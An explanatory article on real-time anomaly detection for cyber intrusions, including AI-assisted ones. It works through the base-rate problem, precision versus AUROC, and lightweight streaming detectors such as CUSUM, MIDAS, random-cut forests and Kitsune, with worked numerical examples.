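# Real-time anomaly detection for AI-assisted cyber intrusions, and the base-rate problem for rare high-impact attacks

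## What intrusion detection watches and how its errors are counted

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in or is abusing access they already have. Software does most of this work because there are too many records for people to read. An intrusion detection system, or monitor, reads records as they arrive and alerts a person to investigate those that look like part of an attack. Some monitors also respond automatically by cutting a connection or blocking an account. Scarfone and Mell (2007) call these intrusion prevention systems in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute has not finalized a later version.

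Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Such a site could produce about a million log records a day, with perhaps one or two attempted intrusions among them. When intrusions are that rare, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts.

### The stages of an intrusion

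An intrusion usually takes several steps. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods by purpose into "tactics". The catalogue lists the tactics in roughly the order of an attack, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (copying data out) and impact (damage, such as encrypting a victim's files). The list for company networks grew from 14 tactics to 15 in April 2026, when MITRE split the tactic of evading defences into hiding from them and disabling them (*Updates*, 2026).

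A simple theft needs only four stages. The attacker gets in, finds accounts and passwords, uses them to move to other machines, and takes data. Typical records of each stage look like this:

| Stage | In login systems | On machines | In network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A login from a new place or device | A web server starting a program it does not normally start | An odd request to a public-facing server |
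| Finding accounts | Runs of failed logins | Reads of the files or memory that hold passwords | Bulk queries to the server that lists accounts |
| Moving between machines | One account opening sessions on many machines | New services, scheduled jobs or remote commands | Connections between machines with no history of contact |
| Taking data | A login to a storage service the account seldom uses | Mass file reads, or a large new archive | A large outgoing flow to an unfamiliar address |

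ATT&CK calls each kind of record a data component. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 106 for company systems, including logon session creation, process creation, file access and network traffic flow.

Employees and administrators also do almost everything in the table. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that an attacker can move between machines by installing remote-access tools, or by using legitimate credentials with the system's built-in tools, "which may be stealthier". In the second case, there may be no malicious file to find.

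The evidence is also scattered across logs, so a monitor has to combine them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) follows an engineer's compromised account through a large computing environment. The account appears first in the access gateway, then in the system that issues credentials, a login session, a privileged command, and finally the low-level requests that a program makes to the operating system. If the attacker copies data out, that leaves traces in storage records and outgoing traffic.

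Some stages of an intrusion leave no usable record, so no scoring method can flag them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises 2025 cases from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that espionage groups deliberately targeted routers and remote-access gateways, which typically cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers.

### Signatures and anomalies

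There are two main ways to decide that a record looks like an attack. The first, signature detection, compares the record with patterns that experts have written down from known attacks. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which are characteristics of a known piece of malware. The comparison is quick and the resulting alert is easy to understand, but an attacker can evade the signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". In its simple form, the method checks each record separately, so it misses an attack made of several steps when no single step matches a signature.

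In anomaly detection, the monitor learns what is normal for a user, a machine or a network, and flags departures from it. The idea goes back to the early 1980s, but Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which gave it a general form, is usually cited as its origin. Denning hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the exploit. In the model, log records include who did what to which object, whether an error occurred, what resources the action used, and when it happened. The monitor uses these records to build profiles, such as how many failed logins an account usually has in an hour.

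One of Denning's tests flags a new value as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, with both figures computed from past values. By Chebyshev's theorem, at most 1/*d*² of values lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *d* = 4, that is at most 6.25%. At Axelsson's million records a day, a monitor that tested one value per record could raise up to 62,500 alerts. The number would be about 63 if the values followed a bell curve, but log data seldom do.

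Current detectors follow the same basic design but use more elaborate models of normality. As *IDSForge* (2026) describes them, they learn from harmless traffic alone, assign each new case a single number called the anomaly score, and raise an alert if that score is at or above a threshold.

Anomaly detection is attractive because it can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, still makes the same distinction as Denning's generation: signatures work on known attacks and fail on new ones, while anomaly detection can catch new ones but produces more false positives when normal behaviour changes. Axelsson adds that anomaly detection can pick up the abuse of legitimate privileges, which is hard to write down as a rule because the account is allowed to perform each individual action. This is important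 for detecting insiders and stolen accounts.

An anomaly monitor's weaknesses come from how it learns what is normal. If an intruder is already active while the monitor builds its profile, the intrusion becomes part of that profile. A fixed profile goes out of date as the organisation changes, a problem known as drift. A profile that updates itself avoids this, but an attacker can start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly, so that the profile comes to include it as normal. Scarfone and Mell note that analysts also often struggle to work out why an anomaly alert fired, which makes the alert slow to confirm or dismiss.

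Most products combine methods. Many add a third method, stateful protocol analysis, which checks traffic against a model of how a protocol should run. For example, a file-transfer client that issues commands before logging in breaks the expected order.

### Why unusual does not mean malicious

Denning's hypothesis is that attacks produce abnormal activity. Detection requires the reverse inference, from abnormal activity to attack, which is much weaker because so much harmless activity is abnormal too. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. A monitor trained on two weeks of network activity may have no record of the job, which looks a lot like data theft when it runs. New employees and new software cause the same problem. An anomaly score measures only how rare an activity is, and the logs often do not record whether anyone authorised it.

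The hypothesis can also fail. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours and opens the files that the account's owner opens every day may never depart from the profile.

Ordinary computing seems to produce a great deal of activity that looks suspicious. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company whose analysts hunt for intruders in customers' systems, receives more than 14 million "detection leads" a day. These result in about 36,000 notifications to customers a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. This ratio is not a false-alert rate, since a lead is a weaker signal than an alert and one intrusion can produce many leads. Customers' own use of AI is increasing the number of leads. CrowdStrike (2026) found that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many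 as manual activity, which makes malicious behaviour harder to tell from expected behaviour.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

To count errors one first has to fix the unit that the monitor judges. This is the scoring window, which might be one log record, one login session, or one machine for one hour. Each window either belongs to an attack or does not, and the monitor either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a monitor watches 100 machines for 100 hours and scores every machine-hour, and that ten of the 10,000 windows belong to attacks, each to a different one (the numbers are invented):

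| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) | 40 |
| No alert | 2 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,958 (true negatives) | 9,960 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Write *I* for "this window belongs to an intrusion" and *A* for "the monitor raises an alert". The rates are then:

- Base rate, or prevalence, P(*I*): the share of all windows that belong to an attack. Here it is 10/10,000, or 0.1%.
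- Detection rate, P(*A* given *I*): the share of attacks that raise an alert, 8/10 or 80%.
- False positive rate, P(*A* given not *I*): the share of harmless windows that raise an alert, 32/9,990 or about 0.32%.
- Precision, P(*I* given *A*): the share of alerts that are real attacks, 8/40 or 20%. Axelsson calls this the Bayesian detection rate.
- Likelihood ratio: how many times likelier an alert is under attack than in normal activity. It is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, about 250 here.

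The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the table, the detector wrongly flags 32 windows, which make up 0.32% of all harmless windows but 80% of all alerts. People use "false alarm rate" for either measure. Even Axelsson, who carefully defines it as the first, elsewhere writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which is the second.

The choice of time window also changes the base rate and the detection rate. An attack that occupies one machine for three hours makes up 3 of the 10,000 machine-hours, a base rate of 0.03%. If the monitor instead scores each machine once for the whole period, the same attack is 1 case in 100, a base rate of 1%. If an hourly monitor alerts in only one of the three hours, its detection rate is one third counted by hour and 100% counted by attack, so published detection rates are comparable only if they use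 the same unit.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here. The monitor in the table is right 99.66% of the time, but one that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in real test data. It uses a dataset of 3.5 million network connections, in which answering "benign" every time is 97.47% accurate and catches no attacks.

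All of these rates except the base rate depend on the threshold. To summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

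A detector might give two attacks scores of 9 and 7, and four harmless cases scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1. The attack scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of an attack and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 0.875. If each harmless case is replaced by a thousand copies, the AUROC is still 0.875, because it always compares one attack with one harmless case and so does not depend on the base rate. But for an analyst who investigates every score of 7 or more, the number of real attacks falls from two in three alerts to two in 1,002.

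### What real time demands

A monitor works in real time if it decides before the attacker finishes, using bounded memory and computation for each event.

How long that leaves depends on the attacker. CrowdStrike (2026) defines "breakout time" as the period between first access and movement onto another system. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, CrowdStrike (2026) reports, data began to leave within four minutes of entry. Criminals also split the work, with one group breaking in and another taking over. Kutscher gives the median time between the two as 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

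The median intruder in Mandiant's cases had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Some stayed for nearly 400 days, and many organisations delete their logs after 90, so the record of the entry was gone before the investigation began. The two companies' figures come from their own cases and leave out intrusions that nobody ever found. But the spread is wide enough that no single deadline covers both spies and faster attackers.

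The scoring window uses up part of the time available to respond. A monitor that scores each machine at the end of every hour cannot react before then. If an intruder enters at a random moment and moves on after 29 minutes, about half the time the intruder moves before the first score. Shorter windows produce scores sooner but base each one on less evidence.

The volume of data limits how much memory and computation a monitor can use for each event. Axelsson's example of a small site in 2000 produces a million records a day, or about 12 a second, which leaves a single process some 86 milliseconds for each. A monitor that compared every new record with all earlier ones would slow down as the history grew and eventually fall behind permanently. A network of 10,000 machines has about 50 million pairs of machines, so keeping a separate profile for each pair would take a lot of memory. A real-time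 monitor therefore has to process each event once and update a compact summary.

In an AI-assisted intrusion, an AI model does part or most of the attacker's work, from writing a single command to running the whole sequence from entry to theft. According to Security Management, CrowdStrike most often saw attackers use models for more limited tasks, such as writing malicious code and the commands to run once inside.

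This raises three questions for defenders. How do monitors turn a stream of events into alerts, and does that still work when an AI model issues the commands? How does the alert threshold trade missed attacks against false alerts? And do banks' methods for detecting card fraud, which is frequent and soon reported by customers, transfer to intrusions that are rare, costly and sometimes undiscovered for a year?

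## Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

The share of a monitor's alerts that are real depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. Suppose the monitor scores *N* windows. Of these, *Nb* belong to attacks, and the monitor raises an alert on *Nbd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) windows are harmless, and it raises an alert on *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Precision is the ratio of real alerts to all alerts, so *N* cancels:

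precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem. It converts P(*A* given *I*), which a tester can measure by running known attacks past the monitor, into P(*I* given *A*), which an analyst looking at an alert wants to know. For the 10,000 machine-hours in the earlier table, where *b* is 0.1%, *d* is 80% and *f* is 0.32%, the formula gives 20%, the same result as counting the alerts.

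People who estimate this probability by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy.

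### Prior odds and the strength of an alert

The formula is easier to use if one compares real alerts with false alerts, instead of with all alerts:

precision / (1 − precision) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

The left side is the odds that an alert is real. The right side is the prior odds, meaning the odds of an attack before any alert, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the medical example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the resulting odds are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

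For half of all alerts to be real, the likelihood ratio has to equal the odds against an attack. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates this ratio for the tools American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. A tool needs a likelihood ratio of 19 at a base rate of 5%, and 99 at a base rate of 1%. For 90% of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, it needs 891.

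Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores cannot help if the new scores keep the cases in the same order. The same cases still lie above the corresponding cut-off, so the likelihood ratio there stays the same. Converting anomaly scores into well-calibrated probabilities in this way makes them easier to read, but no better at separating attacks from harmless activity.

### Axelsson's calculation

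Axelsson assumes that the small site, which produces a million log records a day, faces two attempted intrusions each day. He estimates that each one affects ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in logs. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, precision is about 66%. A more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers precision to 58%. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection.

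Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the site's security officer gets one false alarm a day and at most two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day for the same two intrusions.

One security officer might be able to check 102 alarms in a day, but Axelsson worries that, with 98% of them false, the officer would soon stop taking any of them seriously. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

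Axelsson then looked at whether existing detectors could catch 70% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. All the results classed as anomaly detection had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Several of the systems in the comparison had rates ten to 1,000 times too high, which would put their precision somewhere between 15% and 0.15%. A few came close, including the best signature detector in an evaluation funded by the US military, but the evaluators had used simulated traffic. Axelsson also took the most favorable figure when a study gave a range, so the real gap may have been wider.

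The weakest part of the argument is the base rate, which Axelsson assumed rather than measured. But two attempted intrusions a day is a high rate for a site with a couple of dozen users if the aim is to find serious break-ins, and a lower base rate makes precision worse.

### One intrusion a year

A hypothetical company has 10,000 machines, and its monitor scores each machine once an hour, giving 87.6 million one-hour windows a year. The company suffers one intrusion a year, visible in a single window. The monitor has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, so its likelihood ratio is 9,000.

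The company's monitor raises about 8,760 false alerts a year, or one an hour, and an average of 0.9 real ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.01%, and an analyst who checked every alert would investigate about 9,700 false ones for each real one. At Axelsson's site, a monitor with the same detection rate and false positive rate would have a precision of about 15%. Precision is lower at the company only because its base rate is about 1,750 times lower.

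If the detection rate stays at 0.9, precision depends on the false positive rate as follows:

| False positive rate | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 876,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,760 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 88 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.9 | 51% |

So for half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate must be about 1 in 100 million. A threshold that strict would be hard to set. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, analyse the common practice of setting the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless cases. If new activity resembles the old, a new harmless case exceeds that threshold with probability 1/(*n* + 1). To reach 1 in 100 million, the company would need about 100 million harmless windows, which is nearly 14 months of its own data, and normal activity would probably change in that time.

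Axelsson did not expect the base rate to rise over time, because faster computers produce more log data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. AI assistance could make intrusions more common, but even with 100 intrusions a year instead of one, the company's monitor would have a precision of only about 1%.

Low precision can be acceptable if a missed intrusion would do enough damage, but it means that an alert from this monitor is, on its own, very weak evidence of an attack.

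### Why catching more attacks barely helps

If the company improved its detection rate from 0.9 to 1, precision would rise from 0.0103% to 0.0114%. Axelsson found the same pattern and attributed it to the huge number of harmless events, which multiplies the false positive rate in Bayes' formula.

In the odds form, precision depends on the ratio *d*/*f*, so doubling the detection rate would help as much as halving the false positive rate. But a detection rate of 0.9 cannot double, because it cannot exceed 1, while the false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or 10,000.

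*Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues) compares two detectors at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The first misses 1% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.2%, while the second misses 30% and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second has higher precision (0.7% of its alerts are real attacks, against 0.5% for the first), although it misses thirty times as many attacks.

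Few security teams would prefer it for that reason, and Gu and colleagues do not recommend choosing a detector by precision alone. They propose a measure called intrusion detection capability, which is the fraction by which the monitor's output reduces uncertainty, in the information-theoretic sense, about whether an event is an attack. The first detector scores 0.49 and the second 0.34. Teams can use this measure without estimating the harm from missed attacks, but a team with a limited number of analysts still has to know how many false alerts it will get.

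### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy is as misleading here as in the earlier table, because a monitor that never raised an alert would beat the company's 99.99%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the problem to true negatives, which here are harmless packets that the monitor correctly ignored. Accuracy gives each one the same weight as a caught attack, even though ignoring a harmless packet is worth nothing to a defender and catching an attack may save millions of dollars.

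The absence of an alert is similarly misleading, because it seems more reassuring than it is. When the company's monitor raises no alert for a window, the chance that the window is harmless is over 99.9999998%, but that chance was already about 99.999999% before the monitor checked it.

AUROC stays the same however rare attacks are. Pollanen estimates that for a tool with an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct when half the cases are positive, but only roughly 10% are correct when 3% of cases are positive.

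AUROC also gives almost no weight to the very low false positive rates that matter here. It equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so the part below 1 in 10,000 contributes at most 0.0001. If the curve for the company's monitor runs in straight lines from the origin to its operating point and from there to the top right corner, its AUROC is 0.94995. Lowering the false positive rate at the operating point to 1 in 100 million raises precision from 0.01% to about 50%, but the AUROC rises only to 0.95000, which is the same to three decimal places.

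Gu and colleagues object to AUROC for a related reason. It averages over every possible threshold, but a team runs its monitor at only one.

Real detectors show the same gap. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues built a detector for flooding attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic (*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, 2026). Its AUROC was above 0.9999 on one public dataset. They set the threshold to allow false positives on up to 1% of harmless traffic, and calculated that if one window in 1,000 belonged to an attack, only 14% of the detector's alerts would be correct. At the 340 decisions a second they measured on their test network, it would raise about 7,400 false alerts an hour.

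Changing the threshold to limit the false-positive rate to 0.1% raised the precision to 79%, while the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Neither result could be predicted from the AUROC. Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks.

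### Does the unit of counting create the problem?

One could object that these very low precisions come from dividing activity into millions of units. Analysts don't investigate a network packet by packet, so perhaps precision shouldn't be calculated per packet.

Counting each flagged packet as a separate alert can overstate the workload, because many packets may belong to one connection that an analyst could dismiss in a single step. In Erbacher's example, a network received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 442,000 false alerts an hour. If each one needed its own investigation and an analyst could handle 12 an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher accepts that counting by session is "less problematic".

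*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) lists the choice of unit among the problems with using ROC curves to evaluate intrusion detectors. Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records. Axelsson also concedes that the example may not suit anomaly detectors. Some of them judge a user's behaviour over time to try to tell whether that person really owns the account, and an intruder using a stolen account may leave far more than ten records. Axelsson replies that many attacks, especially those over a network, happen too quickly for a monitor to observe the intruder at length beforehand.

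Suppose the intrusion in the running example is visible in 24 hourly windows instead of one. The monitor now raises 21.6 real alerts on average, alongside the same 8,760 false ones, so precision rises 24-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.25%. All the real alerts concern one intrusion, so the analysts have more chances to notice it, but they have just as many false alerts to review.

Now suppose the company judges each machine once a day instead of once an hour, and that the 24 windows cover one machine for one day. There are 3.65 million machine-days a year, so the base rate is 24 times higher than it was with one visible hour. But the false positive rate rises too. If a machine-day counts as suspicious whenever any of its hours does, and false alerts occur independently, a harmless machine-day has about a 0.24% chance of an alert, which is also 24 times higher. The company gets about 8,750 false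 alerts a year, and precision is back at about 0.01%.

The result is better if false alerts come in clusters. In the extreme case, a machine that triggers one false alert triggers one every hour that day, and grouping them leaves 365 false alerts a year. Precision is then about 0.27%. Grouping saves analysts from investigating the same thing repeatedly, but more than 99% of alerts here are still false.

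Researchers can also change the precision they report by scoring the same alerts differently. Moon and colleagues examined ThreaTrace, a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections. On one dataset it flagged 994 nodes, of which only seven were on its own list of attack nodes, a precision of 0.7%. Its published scoring method also gives credit for attack nodes within two steps of a flagged node and ignores false alerts close to an attack. This method raises the precision of the same 994 alerts to 93.8%.

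An alert's closeness to an attack is weak evidence that the alert was useful, because Moon and colleagues found with another detector that comparable harmless nodes were often close to attack nodes too. This weakens one defence of the generous method, that an alert near an attack leads the analyst to it. The base rate also depends on which nodes are listed as attack nodes. One list for this dataset has 12,852 and another has 46, and Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which is right.

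A larger unit greatly improves precision when the monitor uses it to combine evidence. Suppose the company raises an alert only if a machine looks suspicious in at least two hours of the same day. It would almost certainly still catch the 24-hour intrusion. If false alerts were independent, only about ten harmless machine-days a year would meet this condition, and precision would be about 9%, hundreds of times higher than before.

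But false alerts on the same machine are probably not independent. A new backup job that looks suspicious at nine o'clock probably still looks suspicious at ten. If one in ten of the machines that trigger a false alert does so again that day, about 800 false alerts a year remain and precision is near 0.1%. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly propose judging a larger unit, the whole conversation instead of one clip, to defend against fraud by faked video calls. They also measure whether the defence intervenes before the victim acts, because a correct verdict is of little use afterwards.

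The same limit applies to intrusions, because the two-hour rule cannot raise an alert until the second suspicious hour ends. By then, an intruder who took the average breakout time CrowdStrike measured would already be on another machine.

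## How lightweight monitors score events as they arrive

The two-hour rule works only if the monitor stores which machines looked suspicious earlier in the day. Streaming monitors keep such information in a compact summary of past activity. They compare each new event with the summary to get an anomaly score, usually update the summary, and then discard the event. The summary's contents largely determine which attacks the monitor can detect.

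### Running averages and cumulative sums

The smallest useful summary of an account's failed logins is a single number, such as an exponentially weighted moving average *m* of the hourly counts. When a new count *x* arrives, the monitor scores it by the gap *x* − *m*, then replaces *m* with (1 − *α*)*m* + *αx*. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the average follow recent counts more closely. Many versions also keep a running average of the squared gaps, so that the same gap counts for less on an account whose counts vary widely.

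Suppose an account averages two failed logins an hour and *α* is 0.2. Someone starts guessing its password, and the next four hours bring 3, 9, 8 and 10 failures. The gaps from the average are 1, 6.8, 4.4 and 5.6. The fourth hour looks less unusual than the second, despite having more failures, because the attack has raised the average.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control in the 1950s and is good at finding modest changes that last. It adds up the excess over an allowance *k*:

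*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

With *k* = 4, the same four hours give sums of 0, 5, 9 and 15. If the threshold is 12, the monitor raises an alert in the fourth hour, although no single count reached 12. The zero in the formula stops a long quiet period from building up a negative sum, which would delay the alert for a later attack.

Each update takes an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, so one computer can easily run a separate sum for every account and machine. Choosing *k* is the difficult part. An attack that produces *μ* failures an hour adds *μ* − *k* to the sum each hour, so it reaches a threshold *h* after about *h*/(*μ* − *k*) hours. With the values above, an attack reaches the threshold in two hours at ten failures an hour, in 12 hours at five, and never at four. The test also misses someone who tries one password on each of a thousand accounts, unless the monitor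 keeps another sum for the whole site or for the address the attempts come from.

### Counting connections with sketches

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (Bhatia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes MIDAS, a method that looks for sudden bursts of similar connections. It keeps approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory instead of storing a separate count for every pair of machines.

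MIDAS stores its counts in a count-min sketch, a small table of counters. Each row has its own hash function, a rule that assigns every pair of machines to one column. When a connection arrives, MIDAS adds one to the pair's counter in each row. To look up a pair's count, it takes the smallest of those counters. Several pairs may share a counter, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

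One sketch holds each pair's total so far, *s*, and another holds its count in the current minute, *a*, which MIDAS resets when the next minute begins. After *t* minutes, a pair whose rate has not changed should have about *s*/*t* connections in the current minute. The score measures the departure from that:

score = (*a* − *s*/*t*)² × *t*² / (*s*(*t* − 1))

The score is the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far counts lie from their expected values. If two machines connect twice a minute for nine minutes and then 22 times in the tenth, the total *s* is 40, the expected count per minute is 4, and the score is 90.

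Bhatia and colleagues used two rows of 1,024 columns, so the basic version needs only 4,096 counters, however many machines there are. On a laptop-class processor, it scored the 4.5 million connections in a 1998 test dataset in 0.09 seconds, excluding the time to read the data. SedanSpot, an earlier streaming method, took 68 seconds.

The small table is less accurate on busy networks. With these settings, the estimate exceeds the true count by no more than about 0.3% of all connections in the sketch about 86% of the time. On a network that makes a million connections a minute, an error within that limit can still reach about 2,700, enough to hide a burst of 22. More columns reduce the error. On one dataset with just 50 machines, Bhatia and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 by increasing the columns from 100 to 10,000, and adding more made no difference.

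A variant called MIDAS-R also counts connections by source machine and by destination machine, and reports the highest of the three scores. This lets it detect one machine suddenly contacting many others, even if it contacts each only once. It also carries part of each minute's count into the next, so a burst that spans two minutes is easier to detect. On the 1998 data, these changes raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95.

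Bhatia and colleagues prove that a MIDAS user can set a threshold that keeps the probability of a false positive below any chosen level. The proof assumes that a harmless pair of machines connects at a constant average rate, an assumption that a nightly backup would violate. MIDAS detects bursts of connections, so it is unlikely to detect an intruder who opens a single connection with a stolen password.

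### Cutting the data at random

Counting methods need someone to decide what to count. Random-tree methods instead take a list of features for each event, such as its duration, the bytes sent and the hour of day, and identify events that differ from the rest.

An isolation forest scores events by making random cuts. If five accounts have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 failed logins, a cut at a random point between 1 and 50 separates the last account from all the others 94% of the time. Ordinary values usually need more cuts. The forest typically has about a hundred trees, each grown from a random sample of perhaps 256 events by repeatedly choosing a feature and a cutting point at random. An event's score is 2 to the power −*E*/*c*, where *E* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate it and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 events. An event that takes 4 cuts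 scores 0.76, and one that takes the expected number scores 0.5.

Scoring is quick, but the standard version can't update its trees, so someone has to rebuild the forest as activity changes. Two related methods were designed for streams.

Half-space trees are built before any data arrives, by repeatedly halving the range of a randomly chosen feature. Every node has one counter for the previous batch of events and one for the current batch. A new event passes down each tree, adding to the current counters, and gets a high score if it lands in a region where the previous batch had few events. When the batch is full, its counts replace the old ones. With 25 trees of depth 15, each event takes 375 steps, and memory use stays fixed. But if each batch held 250 events and records arrived at 12 a second, as at Axelsson's site, the monitor's whole record of normal activity would cover about 21 seconds.

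A robust random cut forest keeps a sample of recent events in its trees, and can insert a new event or delete an old one without rebuilding them. To score an event, it divides the number of events on the other side of a cut by the size of the group that contains the event. If a cut separates one event from 255 others, that event scores 255. If a cut separates five nearly identical attack records from 251 other events, each record still scores about 50, so similar attack records do not completely hide one another.

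This method cuts more often along features with a wide range, so byte counts in the millions will get far more cuts than failed logins unless someone rescales the data first. Both this method and the isolation forest also work less well when most features are irrelevant, because few cuts then fall on the feature that would reveal the attack.

### Kitsune and its small neural networks

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed *Kitsune* to learn what traffic is normal while running on a cheap router, without labelled attacks or stored traffic. It uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a list of numbers through a narrow middle layer and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic should reconstruct normal packets well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the square root of the average squared difference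 between input and output. If an autoencoder turns the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the error is about 0.18.

Kitsune handles each packet in three steps:

1. It updates running statistics on the packet's sender and on the traffic between sender and receiver, which yield 115 features. These include packet sizes, packet counts and the delays between packets, measured over five periods from a tenth of a second to a minute.
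2. It divides the features into small groups that tended to vary together during training, and passes each group to its own autoencoder.
3. A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the others as its input. Its own error is the score, so Kitsune can also react to an unusual combination of errors.

The running statistics need very little storage. To track packet sizes, Kitsune keeps the number of packets, the sum of their sizes and the sum of their squares, which together give the mean and the standard deviation. For two packets of 100 and 200 bytes, the stored values are 2, 300 and 50,000, so the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 50. All three values shrink steadily over time. If they have halved when a packet of 600 bytes arrives, the new mean is 375, compared with 300 for an ordinary average.

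Splitting the work among small autoencoders saves a lot of computation. For 198 features, the number used in the speed tests, one large autoencoder needs about 59,000 multiplications per packet. Dividing the features into 35 equal groups would reduce that to about 3,500. The measured speedup was smaller, about fivefold. The rate rose from about 1,000 packets a second to 5,400 on one core of a Raspberry Pi 3B, a small hobbyist computer, and from 7,500 to 37,300 on a desktop PC.

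Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks. Eight targeted a network of surveillance cameras. For the ninth, they infected a camera on a separate Wi-Fi network with Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Kitsune trained on the first million packets of each recording and scored the rest. Overall, it did better than two other streaming methods. It came close to two offline methods, including an isolation forest, and sometimes beat them, even though they could go over the training data many times. Each surveillance camera sent 195 to 350 packets a second on average, so a single core of the Raspberry Pi could have kept up with all eight cameras.

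### Simpler methods often do as well

Kitsune's Mirai result looks weaker next to that of a much simpler detector. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) used the same recording to test a rule that only counts packets in a sliding ten-second window and flags any count far outside the range seen in clean traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune.

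In the Mirai recording, all harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins, 74 minutes in, so a monitor can detect the attack from the packet rate. Kitsune's success on this recording is therefore poor evidence that its neural networks are needed. The packet-rate result does not show that packet counts would catch Mirai on a real network, where an infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

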